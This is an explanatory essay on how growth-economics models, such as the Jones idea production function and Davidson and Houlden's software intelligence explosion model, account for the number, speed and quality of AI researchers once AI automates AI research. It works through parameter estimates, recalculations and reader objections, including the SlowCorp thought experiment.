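# Researcher quality, speed and number in models of AI-automated research

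## How growth models count researchers

Growth economics studies why societies become richer over time. Many of its models attribute long-run growth to new ideas and include an equation, called the idea production function, for how quickly people find them. This equation gives the rate of technological progress based on the existing level of technology and the amount of research effort, usually measured by the number of researchers.

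Forecasters have borrowed the equation to estimate how fast AI would improve if AI systems took over AI research. The headcount fits this use badly because an AI researcher could think many times faster than a human one, have better or worse judgment, and share work with its copies in ways that people cannot. Forecasters disagree about where in the equation those differences belong.

### From ideas to an equation

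The models start from the premise that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. In an example from Charles Jones's *Growth and Ideas* (2004), a firm that wants to double its output of computer chips needs a second factory and a second set of workers, but it does not need to invent the chip again. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person, and a larger population that finds more ideas makes everyone in it richer.

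Jones traces the idea back to William Petty, who wrote in 1682 that one ingenious man is more likely to be found among 4 million people than among 400. In 1968 the economist Edmund Phelps wrote that he would not halve the populations of the past, for fear of losing Mozart. Both men defended large populations because they are more likely to include the occasional exceptional person.

Paul Romer's model put ideas at the centre of growth theory around 1990. The model makes the growth rate of knowledge proportional to the research input, so doubling the input permanently doubles the growth rate. Romer (1989), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, used human capital, roughly labour weighted by skill, as the research input and concluded that a large population is not enough to generate growth.

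The trouble with this form is that the number of researchers kept rising through the twentieth century, and growth should have risen with it. It did not, or hardly. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, puts growth in American income per head at 1.75 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95 percent from 1950 to 1994. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, had already argued that the prediction conflicts with the record of the industrialised economies, and proposed a modified version of Romer's model. In the notation used from here on, the modified equation is:

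growth rate of S = a · N^λ · S^(−β)

S is the level of technology, or of software when the technology is AI. N is the number of researchers, a is a constant that fixes the units, and λ and β are the exponents. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call the equation the Jones law of motion and recover Romer's model from it by setting λ to 1 and β to 0.

The parallel exponent, λ, is the power to which the equation raises the number of researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Jones suggests a value below 1, because some of the extra researchers will duplicate others' work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.6, or 1.52. Ten times as many researchers make progress about 4 times as fast, and a hundred times as many about 16 times as fast. The value 0.6 comes from *How quick and big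 would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), which models what happens after AI takes over AI research. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence about the value of λ.

β, the difficulty exponent, measures how quickly further progress gets harder as technology advances. Two effects pull against each other here. Earlier discoveries can make today's researchers more productive, which Jones calls standing on shoulders. They can also use up the easy finds, as in a pond where each fish caught leaves fewer to catch. A positive β does not require the pond to win outright. Even if each researcher finds more new ideas than before, those ideas may be a smaller fraction of a larger stock, and the equation is about the fraction. With β = 0.25, each doubling of S lowers the growth rate by about 16 percent if N stays the same.

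Steady growth then needs a growing research workforce. Growth settles at the rate where rising N speeds it up as much as rising S slows it down, and technology then grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. Erdil and colleagues call this ratio r, the returns to research. It is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input, measured in person-years, doubles. If r is 0.5 and the workforce grows by 3 percent a year, technology grows by 1.5 percent a year. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has fallen, which fits a β above zero.

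### Closing the loop

Jones takes population growth as given from outside the model, and for human researchers that is a reasonable shortcut: a better transistor does not produce more physicists. With AI researchers the shortcut fails. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI system, and if those copies do the research, N doubles along with S. Replacing N with a multiple of S gives:

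growth rate of S = constant · S^(λ−β)

Each doubling of software (S) takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ exceeds β, which is the same condition as r > 1, doublings get shorter and growth speeds up. If the exponents are equal, growth is exponential at a steady rate. If λ is smaller than β, software still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI does all the research.

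*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the mechanism with a toy model. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The same hardware can then run two AIs. If the second doubling needs six papers, the two AIs take three months. If the third needs 18, four AIs take four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last because the number of papers needed triples while the number of AIs only doubles.

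Suppose instead that each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, so two, then three, then four and a half. The second doubling takes a month and a half, the third takes just over a month, and infinitely many doublings finish within eight months. That total isn't meant literally. Forethought expects physical limits to slow progress at some point, though it's unclear how far off they are. In the notation above, λ = 1 in both cases, while β is about 1.6 in the first and about 0.6 in the second.

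*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) mainly argues that a feedback loop alone does not guarantee acceleration. Its example of a loop that did accelerate is human population growth. More people had more ideas about farming, better farming fed more people, and the population doubled in less and less time. It took about 1,100 years from the start of the common era to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only the 40 years up to 2000 to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion.

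### Adding compute

AI research also needs experiments, and experiments need computing power. Davidson and Houlden therefore build research effort out of two inputs, researchers and compute for experiments, C:

growth rate of S = a · (N^α · C^(1−α))^λ · S^(−β)

The expression in the brackets is a Cobb-Douglas function. The labour share, α, is the weight given to research labour relative to compute. With α = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers while compute stays fixed multiplies research effort by 1.41. Once the parallel exponent is applied, progress is 1.23 times as fast, compared with 1.52 times in the equation without compute.

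When the loop is closed again with C held constant, the growth rate is proportional to S^(λα−β). Growth now accelerates only if λα exceeds β, and r becomes λα/β. The median values in Davidson and Houlden are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2. Growth then accelerates slightly, with each doubling taking about 97 percent as long as the one before. If α is 0.4 and the other two values stay the same, growth slows over time.

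The range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so it includes both clear stalls and steep acceleration. The three medians are also less independent than they look, because the best evidence is about r, which researchers can estimate by comparing the growth of software with the growth of research input. Once λ and α are chosen, β is whatever value fits that r.

The Cobb-Douglas form also fixes the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. A taxi firm with ten cars gains nothing from an eleventh driver on the same shift, because drivers cannot replace cars, so the elasticity is zero. A restaurant kitchen that is short of stoves has more flexibility, since extra cooks can prepare more cold dishes and waste less time at each burner. A Cobb-Douglas function always has an elasticity of exactly one, so extra cooks always add meals, but each adds fewer than the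 last. With equal weights on cooks and stoves, a hundred times as many cooks using the same stoves make ten times as many meals. A real kitchen could not keep increasing its output this way for long. With an elasticity below one, output approaches a limit that depends on the number of stoves, however many cooks the owner hires. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their model relies on an important assumption that the elasticity between research labour and compute is one.

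### What the headcount leaves out

These growth models use N, the number of researchers, which counts each researcher equally regardless of speed or ability. Ten people who share their results count the same as ten who unknowingly run the same experiment.

Growth economists know that counting heads is a simplification. In his fuller model, Jones replaces the number of researchers with their human capital, which is headcount multiplied by skill per person, so doubling everyone's skill has the same effect as doubling the headcount. But he also assumes that all labour is identical, so the model cannot represent an exceptional researcher. Erdil and colleagues mention a related difficulty in measuring research input: the next researcher a field hires may be less productive than its current average.

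It is unclear what to count when the researchers are AI systems. Forethought estimates that the hardware needed to train a leading AI system in early 2025 could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. But the first systems able to do all of AI research might need thousands of seconds of processing to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts.

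Developers can also use better software to run more copies, run each copy faster, or train a more capable model. Only running more copies literally changes N. This choice doesn't arise in the toy model with the papers, which assumes that every AI is equally productive and that improvement only makes AIs cheaper to run.

A research workforce can in fact improve along four margins:

- Number, N, is how many researchers work at the same time.
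- Serial speed, v, is how many hours of thought one researcher completes, step after step, in one hour of clock time.
- Quality, q, is how much more progress one researcher makes than another with the same time and resources. One component of it is research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.
- Coordination is how well the researchers divide the work, pass on what they find and avoid repeating one another.

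The equation has no separate parameter for coordination. The closest is λ, since duplicated work is the usual reason for setting it below 1. A group that duplicated less work would have a λ closer to 1.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly distinguished three forms that an intellect far beyond the human could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many general domains, according to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* entry. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", in the words of the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* entry. Bostrom's collective form covers two of the four margins, because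 adding more intellects and organising them better would each improve it.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, compares the forms to ways of being a better baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones. It also gives an example closer to research, finding a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would, unless they have a clever way to split the search. The guide adds that quality is harder to quantify than speed or number, because it is not obvious what ten times the quality would be.

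There are four main views on how to model researchers who differ in quality and speed as well as number. One is to convert everything into effective researchers, the number of standard researchers who would make the same progress, and use that number as N. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes a similar approach when it adds up the "cognitive labour" of AI systems and compares its growth with that of human labour. Another is to give serial speed a separate and larger effect, on the grounds that one researcher who thinks thirty times as fast avoids the duplication that slows thirty researchers working in parallel. Some forecasters put the most weight on research taste and expect the largest gains from AI that chooses better experiments. Others hold that compute, experiment time and other inputs limit the gains from any improvement in researchers.

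## Converting speed and quality into extra researchers

Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and Thomas Houlden, in work for Forethought, convert speed and quality into a number of effective researchers. If one AI makes as much progress as five standard researchers, it counts as five in the idea production function. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use a related count for research across the whole economy.

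In the common notation, the headcount N becomes a number of effective researchers:

effective researchers = N · e(v, q)

Here e is the number of standard researchers that one researcher of speed v and quality q is worth. Nothing else in the equation changes, but e is hard to find.

### What it means for software to double

Better software can give a developer more copies of an AI or a smarter AI, and Davidson and Houlden measure both in the same unit. By their definition, software has doubled when the AI running on a given set of chips is as useful for research as twice as many copies of the old AI would be. If a new version needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so software has doubled. If it needs the same computing power but has better judgment, software has doubled if it speeds up research as much as two copies of the old version would.

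The definition makes the research loop easy to close, because the number of effective researchers rises in proportion to S by construction. But r then has to be in the same unit. The historical data show how quickly human researchers made software more efficient, not how many extra copies the improvements were worth, so a conversion between the two is needed.

How many extra researchers a gain in speed or quality is equivalent to depends on how much extra copies help. In Davidson and Houlden's model, multiplying the number of copies by k multiplies the pace of progress by k^(λα). Their median for λα is 0.3, so an improvement that doubles the pace of progress is equivalent to having about ten times as many copies (2^(1/0.3)). Their range for λα is 0.15 to 0.6, and the same improvement is equivalent to about 100 times as many copies at 0.15 but only about three times as many at 0.6. A huge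 number of effective researchers can therefore mean either that the AI is very good or that extra copies add very little.

Davidson and Houlden use the conversion only for what happens after the sudden jump when AI first takes over research. They estimate the jump itself with a simple calculation, in which thinking speed has a larger effect than the number of researchers, and get a 15-fold speed-up.

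### Effective researchers across the economy

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would make an equal contribution. They put that number into the idea production function with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which they take from Bloom and colleagues' work on the American economy. S now stands for the productivity of the whole economy, where ideas get harder to find much faster than in AI software. The ratio λ/β, r, is about 0.31, so if the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, productivity grows by 1.25 percent.

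They then ask how many effective researchers it would take to fit a century of progress into ten years. Progress has to run ten times as fast, which on the first day takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as many researchers. To hold that pace as ideas get harder to find, the number then has to grow by 40 percent a year, ten times the usual rate. Together, the initial jump and the later growth multiply the number of effective researchers by about 620 over the decade. If the whole increase is spread evenly instead, the number has to double about once a year.

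That requirement is small compared with the trends in AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running an AI of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run it grows 2.5-fold. Together these could multiply the number of AI researchers by 25 a year. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows only fivefold a year after AI matches human researchers, but that is still a ten-million-fold increase in a decade, enough for more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate. This can happen even with an r of 0.31, because in their model the AI workforce grows with AI software and chips and can expand before productivity rises across the whole economy.

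The 25-fold figure is a count of copies, based on the assumption that developers put every gain into running more AIs of the same ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't estimate how much abilities beyond the human level would add, but they expect it to be a lot. One of their examples is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player alive, beat "the world", a team in which four world-class players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. The game is good evidence that ability matters, but it also illustrates the difficulty of expressing ability as a headcount. If tens of thousands of people were not enough to beat Kasparov, it is hard to say how many average players he should count as.

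### From computer vision to an estimate of r

MacAskill and Moorhouse can leave out quality because their conclusion would hold even if their estimates were off by orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden need to include it because whether AI software progress accelerates depends on whether their r is above or below 1.

They start from Erdil and colleagues' estimate that r is about 1.4 for the efficiency of training computer vision systems. Forethought gives a range of 0.8 to 2.4 and notes that the average quality of the researchers may have changed over the period. If so, some of the effect attributed to the number of researchers is due to the change in their quality. The central estimates for other kinds of software vary widely: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning systems use their training data, and 3.5 for programs that solve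 logic problems.

The first adjustment is for capability. A developer that becomes twice as efficient at training can produce the old model with half the compute, or use the same compute to train a better one. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the better model is worth about two doublings in the number of copies. Half a doubling is an actual increase in copies, because they expect the new model to need less compute to run, by a factor of √2. The other one and a half doublings represent higher quality. Small machine learning experiments suggested a total of about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. They gave the experiments more weight and settled on 2, which raises r from 1.4 to 2.8.

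Davidson and Houlden next add improvements that the computer vision figure omits, those that developers make after a model's main training, for example by fine-tuning it, prompting it better or building tools around it. Such methods can let an AI think faster, which could matter a great deal, but returns may diminish steeply if the underlying model stays the same. To account for these improvements, they raise r by a factor of 1.45, to about 4, based on judgment rather than calculation.

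The remaining adjustments lower r. The human researchers in the data had more computing power every year, and some of their progress came from running extra experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI researchers will have a fixed amount of computing power. They reduce r only to 3 because they think the most important experiments use about as much computing power as training a leading model. Those experiments needed more computing power as more became available, so researchers could never run many more of them.

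Larger hardware also helped because some algorithms work only at a certain scale, so each new scale made new, easy discoveries possible. To remove this effect, Davidson and Houlden use an OpenAI study of image recognition that held performance fixed. It found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with every 9 months in the data from Epoch, Erdil and colleagues' research group. Multiplying 3 by 9/16 gives 1.7.

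Finally, they expect AI software to become more like other fields, where returns to research fall off faster. They assume that software can improve tenfold about ten more times before it reaches its limits, and that r falls steadily to zero along the way, so each tenfold improvement lowers r by a tenth of its starting value. They expect about three such improvements by 2030, which would lower r from 1.7 to 1.2.

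| Adjustment | Factor | r | r without the capability step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer vision data | | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| More capable models | 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Improvements after training | 1.45 | 4 | 2.0 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Fixed scale of hardware | 0.56 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The last column is recalculated from Davidson and Houlden's figures and is not a result they report. It omits the doubling for capability but keeps everything else. Because every step is a multiplication, this halves the final value of r from 1.2 to 0.6, which makes progress slow down instead of accelerate. If r stayed at 0.6, each doubling of software would take about 15 percent longer than the one before, and after ten doublings progress would be at a quarter of its initial speed. If r stayed at 1.2, progress would be about 40 percent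 faster after ten doublings.

A much smaller change would also matter. Replacing the 2 doublings with the 1.7 from the machine learning experiments gives an r of 1.0, exactly the threshold for acceleration. Using the 2.5 from human productivity gives 1.5. So whether the loop accelerates depends on which of these two rough estimates of the value of quality is used.

An appendix to the paper considers only runtime efficiency, which is how much compute it takes to run an AI of a given ability. Its estimate of r is between about 1 and 2, well above 0.6, so reducing the compute needed per copy might keep progress accelerating even if the AI never became smarter. But 0.6 may also be too high, because it counts each doubling of training efficiency as a full doubling of copies. Davidson and Houlden's own conversion counts only half a doubling as literal copies, and on that basis the result would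 be 0.3.

Davidson and Houlden also use the exchange rate to estimate how fast software was improving before AI took over the research. They think training efficiency has been doubling about every six months, counting improvements made after training. Because each of those doublings is worth two doublings of the number of copies, they set the doubling time of software at three months.

One reader in the online discussion of Davidson and Houlden was uneasy about combining so many things into one quantity called software. He wanted the model at least to separate efficiency from quality, and perhaps speed from the number of copies, and he suspected some double counting in the parameters. Another reader thought the model looked far more rigorous than the guesses that went into it. Davidson answered that the model is only four lines of code and that writing the guesses down lets other people change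 them. That is a fair defence of the method, but the 1.2 figure can still be no more reliable than the exchange rate.

### Chaining standard deviations

In the same discussion, Davidson starts by comparing people with each other, because a superhuman AI seems very hard to compare directly with a crowd of ordinary people. He expresses researcher quality in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely a group varies. Someone one standard deviation above average is better than about 84 percent of the group. He supposes that making researchers better by one standard deviation has the same effect as tripling their number, and that either change makes progress 1.5 times as fast. He then assumes that each further standard deviation multiplies the speed of progress by another 1.5.

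Two steps make progress 2.25 times as fast, which is equivalent to having nine times as many researchers. Six steps make it about 11 times as fast, equivalent to 729 times as many. The speed-up grows much more slowly than the equivalent headcount because extra researchers have steeply diminishing returns in the model.

How far such a chain might have to reach depends partly on how much ability an AI gains as its training improves. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, roughly estimates the effect of a tenfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Such an increase might give three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and about 1.2 standard deviations of ability, all at once. The ability figure comes largely from exams and programming contests. GPT-4,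 for example, scored around one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 after an increase of perhaps 10 to 30 times in effective compute. Applying these results to research ability requires a further extrapolation.

Redwood Research's central guess is that effective compute grows a millionfold in the first year after full automation, which would raise ability by 7.2 standard deviations. By Davidson's illustrative numbers, that gain would make research about 18 times as fast and be equivalent to having 2,700 times as many researchers. In a profession of 2 million people, the best person is only about five standard deviations above the median, and the AI would start near that level. Almost all of the rise would therefore lie beyond the range in which anyone has compared one researcher with another.

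A reader of Davidson and Houlden objected that the method fails here. A few months into such a period, the best AI might produce advances that no number of humans working in parallel could produce in a month. The reader gave the example of a smart person who could memorise and understand the entire internet. That person would approach every problem from a new direction and might find many easy discoveries that everyone else had missed. The rate at which ordinary researchers have run out of easy ideas would then be a poor guide to how soon this person would run out. The same might be true of each new AI that became the most intelligent researcher in the world.

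Davidson agreed with much of this. He expects a large part of the progress, probably most of it, to come from smarter AI rather than from more copies or faster thinking, and he accepts that no crowd of average people could match a super-genius. He defends the model by arguing that it makes two unrealistic assumptions that roughly cancel out. It converts better minds into extra copies, and it assumes that extra copies keep helping at the same rate however many there already are. The second assumption would be absurd for real copies, but it is reasonable if most of the "copies" stand for better minds and better minds keep helping.

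The defence works as bookkeeping. Davidson converts a 1.5-fold speed-up into three times as many researchers, and the model converts them back into a 1.5-fold speed-up. Because the 729 researchers never have to exist, it doesn't matter that a real group of that size would fail. But this cancellation doesn't apply to real copies. If developers put their gains into millions of identical AIs, the model still assigns the full benefit to each further doubling of their number.

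It also leaves open whether the sixth standard deviation is worth as much as the first. The reader's argument about undiscovered easy ideas suggests that it could be worth more. Davidson thought this could be tested in principle by checking whether the returns to ability rise towards the top of the human range, and he guessed that they do. Redwood Research is less sure. The best research scientists at AI companies appear to be much better than the median, so returns to ability probably do not fade within the human range, but they could fade soon after it. Redwood's example of ability far beyond the human range is Go, where it thinks a program built with today's methods could easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Such an advantage may be less useful in research than in Go, because a researcher with brilliant ideas may still have to wait for an experiment.

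### A fourfold gain or a twofold one

The objection prompted Davidson to check his exchange rate. In the discussion of Davidson and Houlden, he calculated that his median parameters imply a 4-fold speed-up in research for each tenfold increase in effective compute. The rest of the model gives the same number, because if every doubling of effective compute is worth two doublings of copies, a tenfold increase is worth 100 times as many copies, and 100^0.3 is about 4.

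Davidson then estimated the figure another way. He started with a survey, conducted for the *AI 2027* forecasting scenario, that asked AI company researchers how much more a company would achieve with top researchers instead of median ones. He combined it with Redwood Research's estimate of how much effective compute separates a weaker expert from a stronger one. The result was only 2.2, and he said he might have given too much weight to gains in quality.

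Davidson's first result was lower still, at 1.5. Another participant noticed that he had used the wrong survey answer, 2.5, which was the speed-up from replacing a company's actual staff with top researchers. The actual staff already includes some top researchers, whereas when an AI workforce improves, all of it improves together. The right comparison was between a company staffed entirely by median researchers and one staffed entirely by the best, which gave a speed-up of 6.25. Davidson accepted the correction. It accounts for the whole change from 1.5 to 2.2, since 6.25 is the square of 2.5 and 2.2 is roughly the square of 1.5.

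Davidson also distrusted a low figure because of what it implied when combined with his other assumptions. Doubling effective compute to get a better AI would speed up research less than running twice as many copies of the old one, which seemed wrong to him. With λα at 0.3, twice as many copies make research 1.23 times as fast. If a tenfold increase in effective compute makes research 1.5 times as fast, a doubling makes it only 1.13 times as fast. With the corrected figure of 2.2, a doubling makes it 1.27 times as fast, slightly more than doubling the number of copies does.

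Part of the remaining gap may come from comparing different quantities. Redwood Research assumes that a tenfold increase in effective compute also allows three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed, while the 2.2 reflects only the gain in ability. Adding the copies and the speed, and treating speed as no better than extra copies, brings the total to about 3.3. Davidson noted that this would narrow the difference but did not estimate by how much.

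The gap matters because acceleration needs a speed-up of at least 3.2 per tenfold increase, if every other step in Davidson and Houlden's chain stays the same. Their estimate of 4 gives the published r of 1.2. The corrected estimate of 2.2 gives about 0.7, and 3.3 gives almost exactly 1. These conversions to r are again recalculations, not figures from the discussion. The participant who found the error thought that 4 would still lie inside a reasonable 90 percent range around the lower estimate, but that range would also include many values at which the loop stalls.

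## The case that faster thinking is worth more than extra researchers

Speed may be worth more than number, so counting one fast researcher as several ordinary ones may undervalue speed. Suppose a proof has thirty steps, each step takes a day, and nobody can start a step before the previous one is finished. Thirty mathematicians need thirty days, the same as one working alone. A mathematician who thinks thirty times as fast needs one day. If the steps don't depend on each other, both the group of thirty and the fast mathematician finish in a day.

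Parallel labour is work that researchers do at the same time, and it grows with their number, N. Serial labour is the sequence of thinking that one researcher completes, with each step building on the last, and it grows with speed, v. A fast researcher can do a team's separate tasks one after another, but thirty people working for a day each can't produce a month of consecutive thought.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on human effort in AI-assisted work, draws on two older results that explain why teams fall behind. Amdahl's law (1967) limits the gain from parallel work by the share of a job that must be done in sequence. If that share is a tenth, no number of workers can finish more than ten times as fast. Brooks's law (1975) concerns communication overhead, which grows with the square of a team's size. A team of thirty has 435 pairs of people who might need to talk to each other.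 A single fast researcher speeds up the sequential part as well as the rest, and doesn't have to communicate with teammates.

Thirty people have one advantage over a single faster person, because they may each know different things. Copies of the same AI start out knowing the same things, so the case for speed over number is stronger for them.

### Thirty times as many, thirty times as fast

Davidson and Houlden put numbers on this when they estimate how much research speeds up at the moment AI takes it over. They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. In this calculation the parallel exponent applies only to the number of researchers:

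growth rate of S = a · (v · N^λ)^α · C^(1−α) · S^(−β)

With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, thirty times as many researchers make progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast. Thirty times the speed makes it 30^0.5, or 5.5, times as fast. Together the two changes give a speed-up of about 15. (Davidson and Houlden print the first exponent as α to the power λ, which would give 9.4. Their result of 2.8 comes from the product, αλ.)

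Achieving the same 5.5-fold gain through headcount alone would take about 290 times as many researchers. More generally, multiplying speed by v has the same effect as multiplying the number of researchers by v^(1/λ), so doubling speed is equivalent to having about 3.2 times as many researchers. Speed has this advantage in the formula only because of the penalty on parallel work. If λ were 1, doubling speed and doubling the number of researchers would have the same effect.

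Davidson and Houlden's main equation instead applies λ to labour and compute together, so speed counts the same as number. The 900-fold increase in labour then makes progress 7.7 times as fast (900^0.3), about half the other figure.

Which version is right depends on what λ represents. If it represents only researchers duplicating each other's work, it shouldn't apply to faster thinking. If it also covers effort arriving faster than anyone can use the results, it would apply to faster thinking too. Davidson and Houlden don't choose between the two. They compare the estimate of 15 with surveys and other estimates, decide to be cautious, and start their simulations with a speed-up of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8.

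### Three companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland argue for a large speed-up without using a growth equation. They compare three imaginary AI companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of running one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
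| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company's after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp is a leading AI company of the near future, with around 300 experienced AI researchers and a much larger group of more typical technology workers. AutomatedCorp is the same kind of company after AI takes over the research. It has 200,000 AIs that think 50 times as fast as people, numbers close to those in the *AI 2027* forecast. Each AI does 50 years of thinking in a calendar year, so the table lists the company as having 50 years and a fiftieth of the chips. SlowCorp differs from NormalCorp in the opposite direction, with a week instead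 of a year, a fifth of the staff and nobody above the median.

Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. If so, NormalCorp makes progress at least ten times as fast as SlowCorp. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp increases speed by a similar factor and headcount by a larger one, so it should also make progress at least ten times as fast. Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be far slower than NormalCorp, but that AutomatedCorp would hardly be faster, has to explain why extra speed stops helping right around the human level.

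Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans, but have about as much computing power as a human company and researchers no better than its median. The aliens could wonder whether thinking 50 times as fast would help them much. If SlowCorp really is much less productive than NormalCorp, any general argument that it wouldn't help the aliens is wrong, and humans could make the same argument about their own speedup. Unless humans have specific evidence that they are near a limit, such as experiments that vary the amount of labour, they should expect roughly as much benefit from a 50-fold speedup as the aliens should.

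Headcount is the only factor that Greenblatt and Lifland treat asymmetrically. SlowCorp has 800 staff, a fifth of NormalCorp's 4,000, while AutomatedCorp has 200,000, 50 times as many as NormalCorp. They treat the two steps as equally valuable, which implies a λ of about 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, since 5^0.7 is 3.1 and 50^0.3 is 3.2. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a reason for λ to fall like this. A fast-growing AI workforce could start with the tasks that are easiest to divide, leaving harder ones for later recruits.

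The guesses fit Davidson and Houlden's 15-fold calculation surprisingly well. Applied to these companies with λ at 0.6, their formula gives a factor of 11 for the first step and 23 for the second. With Greenblatt and Lifland's falling λ, it gives between 12 and 13 for both. These recalculations ignore the differences in quality, and in each case speed alone contributes a factor of 7. Davidson and Houlden assume that α is 0.5, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation, but someone who shares Greenblatt's intuition about SlowCorp is in effect assuming something similar.

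### Is SlowCorp a fair comparison?

SlowCorp may look bad because people need time to get started on a project, which has little to do with how much thinking they can do. They may therefore achieve more than 50 times as much in a year as in a week. Greenblatt and Lifland raise this problem and suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks with the same total compute. They add that 50 years might also be worth more than 50 times as much as one year, but accept that the one-week limit is probably harsher.

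One reader raised a more damaging objection, that SlowCorp would have to abandon overnight the methods AI companies have developed around the present ratio of labour to compute. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s per researcher, and it is hard to see what anyone would do with them. It couldn't even complete a normal training run, which takes longer than a week. If researchers had always been this scarce and slow, training runs would finish in a day and software would handle much of the routine tuning. The reader agreed that even an adapted SlowCorp would be slower than NormalCorp, but didn't know by how much.

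Greenblatt and Lifland had anticipated a related worry, that a company that has balanced its spending on staff and chips might lose a lot from a large cut to either but gain little from a large increase. A farm, similarly, grows far less wheat with a hundredth of its usual water but hardly any more with a hundred times the usual amount. They answered that the compute available for AI research had grown more than ten-millionfold since AlexNet, a 2012 image recognition system, so the field can't depend on the amounts of its inputs staying within a narrow range. The reader replied that this growth happened over time and the field adapted along the way.

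The objection seems right, and it undermines the factor of ten, because Greenblatt's guess is about a company that has had no time to adapt. The slow aliens don't support the factor either, since they would have adapted long ago. But as the reader acknowledged, the objection is weaker against AutomatedCorp itself, which has so much thinking time that it could probably work out new methods.

Another reader objected that ten times as many chips generally can't finish a training run ten times as fast, because moving data between them becomes a bottleneck, so SlowCorp's half a billion chips are worth less than they appear. Greenblatt and Lifland replied that readers should set this aside, for instance by imagining that SlowCorp's chips are 50 times faster and AutomatedCorp's 50 times slower. The reader pointed out that SlowCorp would then also need faster networks, deliveries and access to websites.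 He agreed to ignore all of that but found he couldn't, which is a weakness in an argument that relies on intuition. Greenblatt and Lifland thought that deliveries and the like matter little to AI progress over a year.

A third reader preferred a speed-up of 10 to one of 20 because large organisations are hard to run. A thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt and Lifland answered with a λ of 0.4, about the harshest value they had heard of. At that value, having 50 times as many workers would still be worth roughly a 5-fold increase in speed, and AutomatedCorp would have that in addition to its 50-fold speed increase. The reader's point is a good reason to expect less from AutomatedCorp's extra workers, but it doesn't apply to their speed.

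### How fast AI systems think

Only part of the 50-fold speed in the thought experiment comes from faster thinking. Greenblatt and Lifland attribute a factor of 3 to working around the clock. The remaining factor of about 17 also includes some gains from better coordination and from handing easy tasks to weaker, faster models.

Working around the clock is already realistic for AI models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* described the company's leading models as able to work for hours, days or weeks without intervention. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the first of its Fable models, from June 2026, as suited to tasks that last for days. Counting nonstop work as a factor of 3 assumes that a human works 56 of the week's 168 hours, so it is a low estimate for anyone who works 40.

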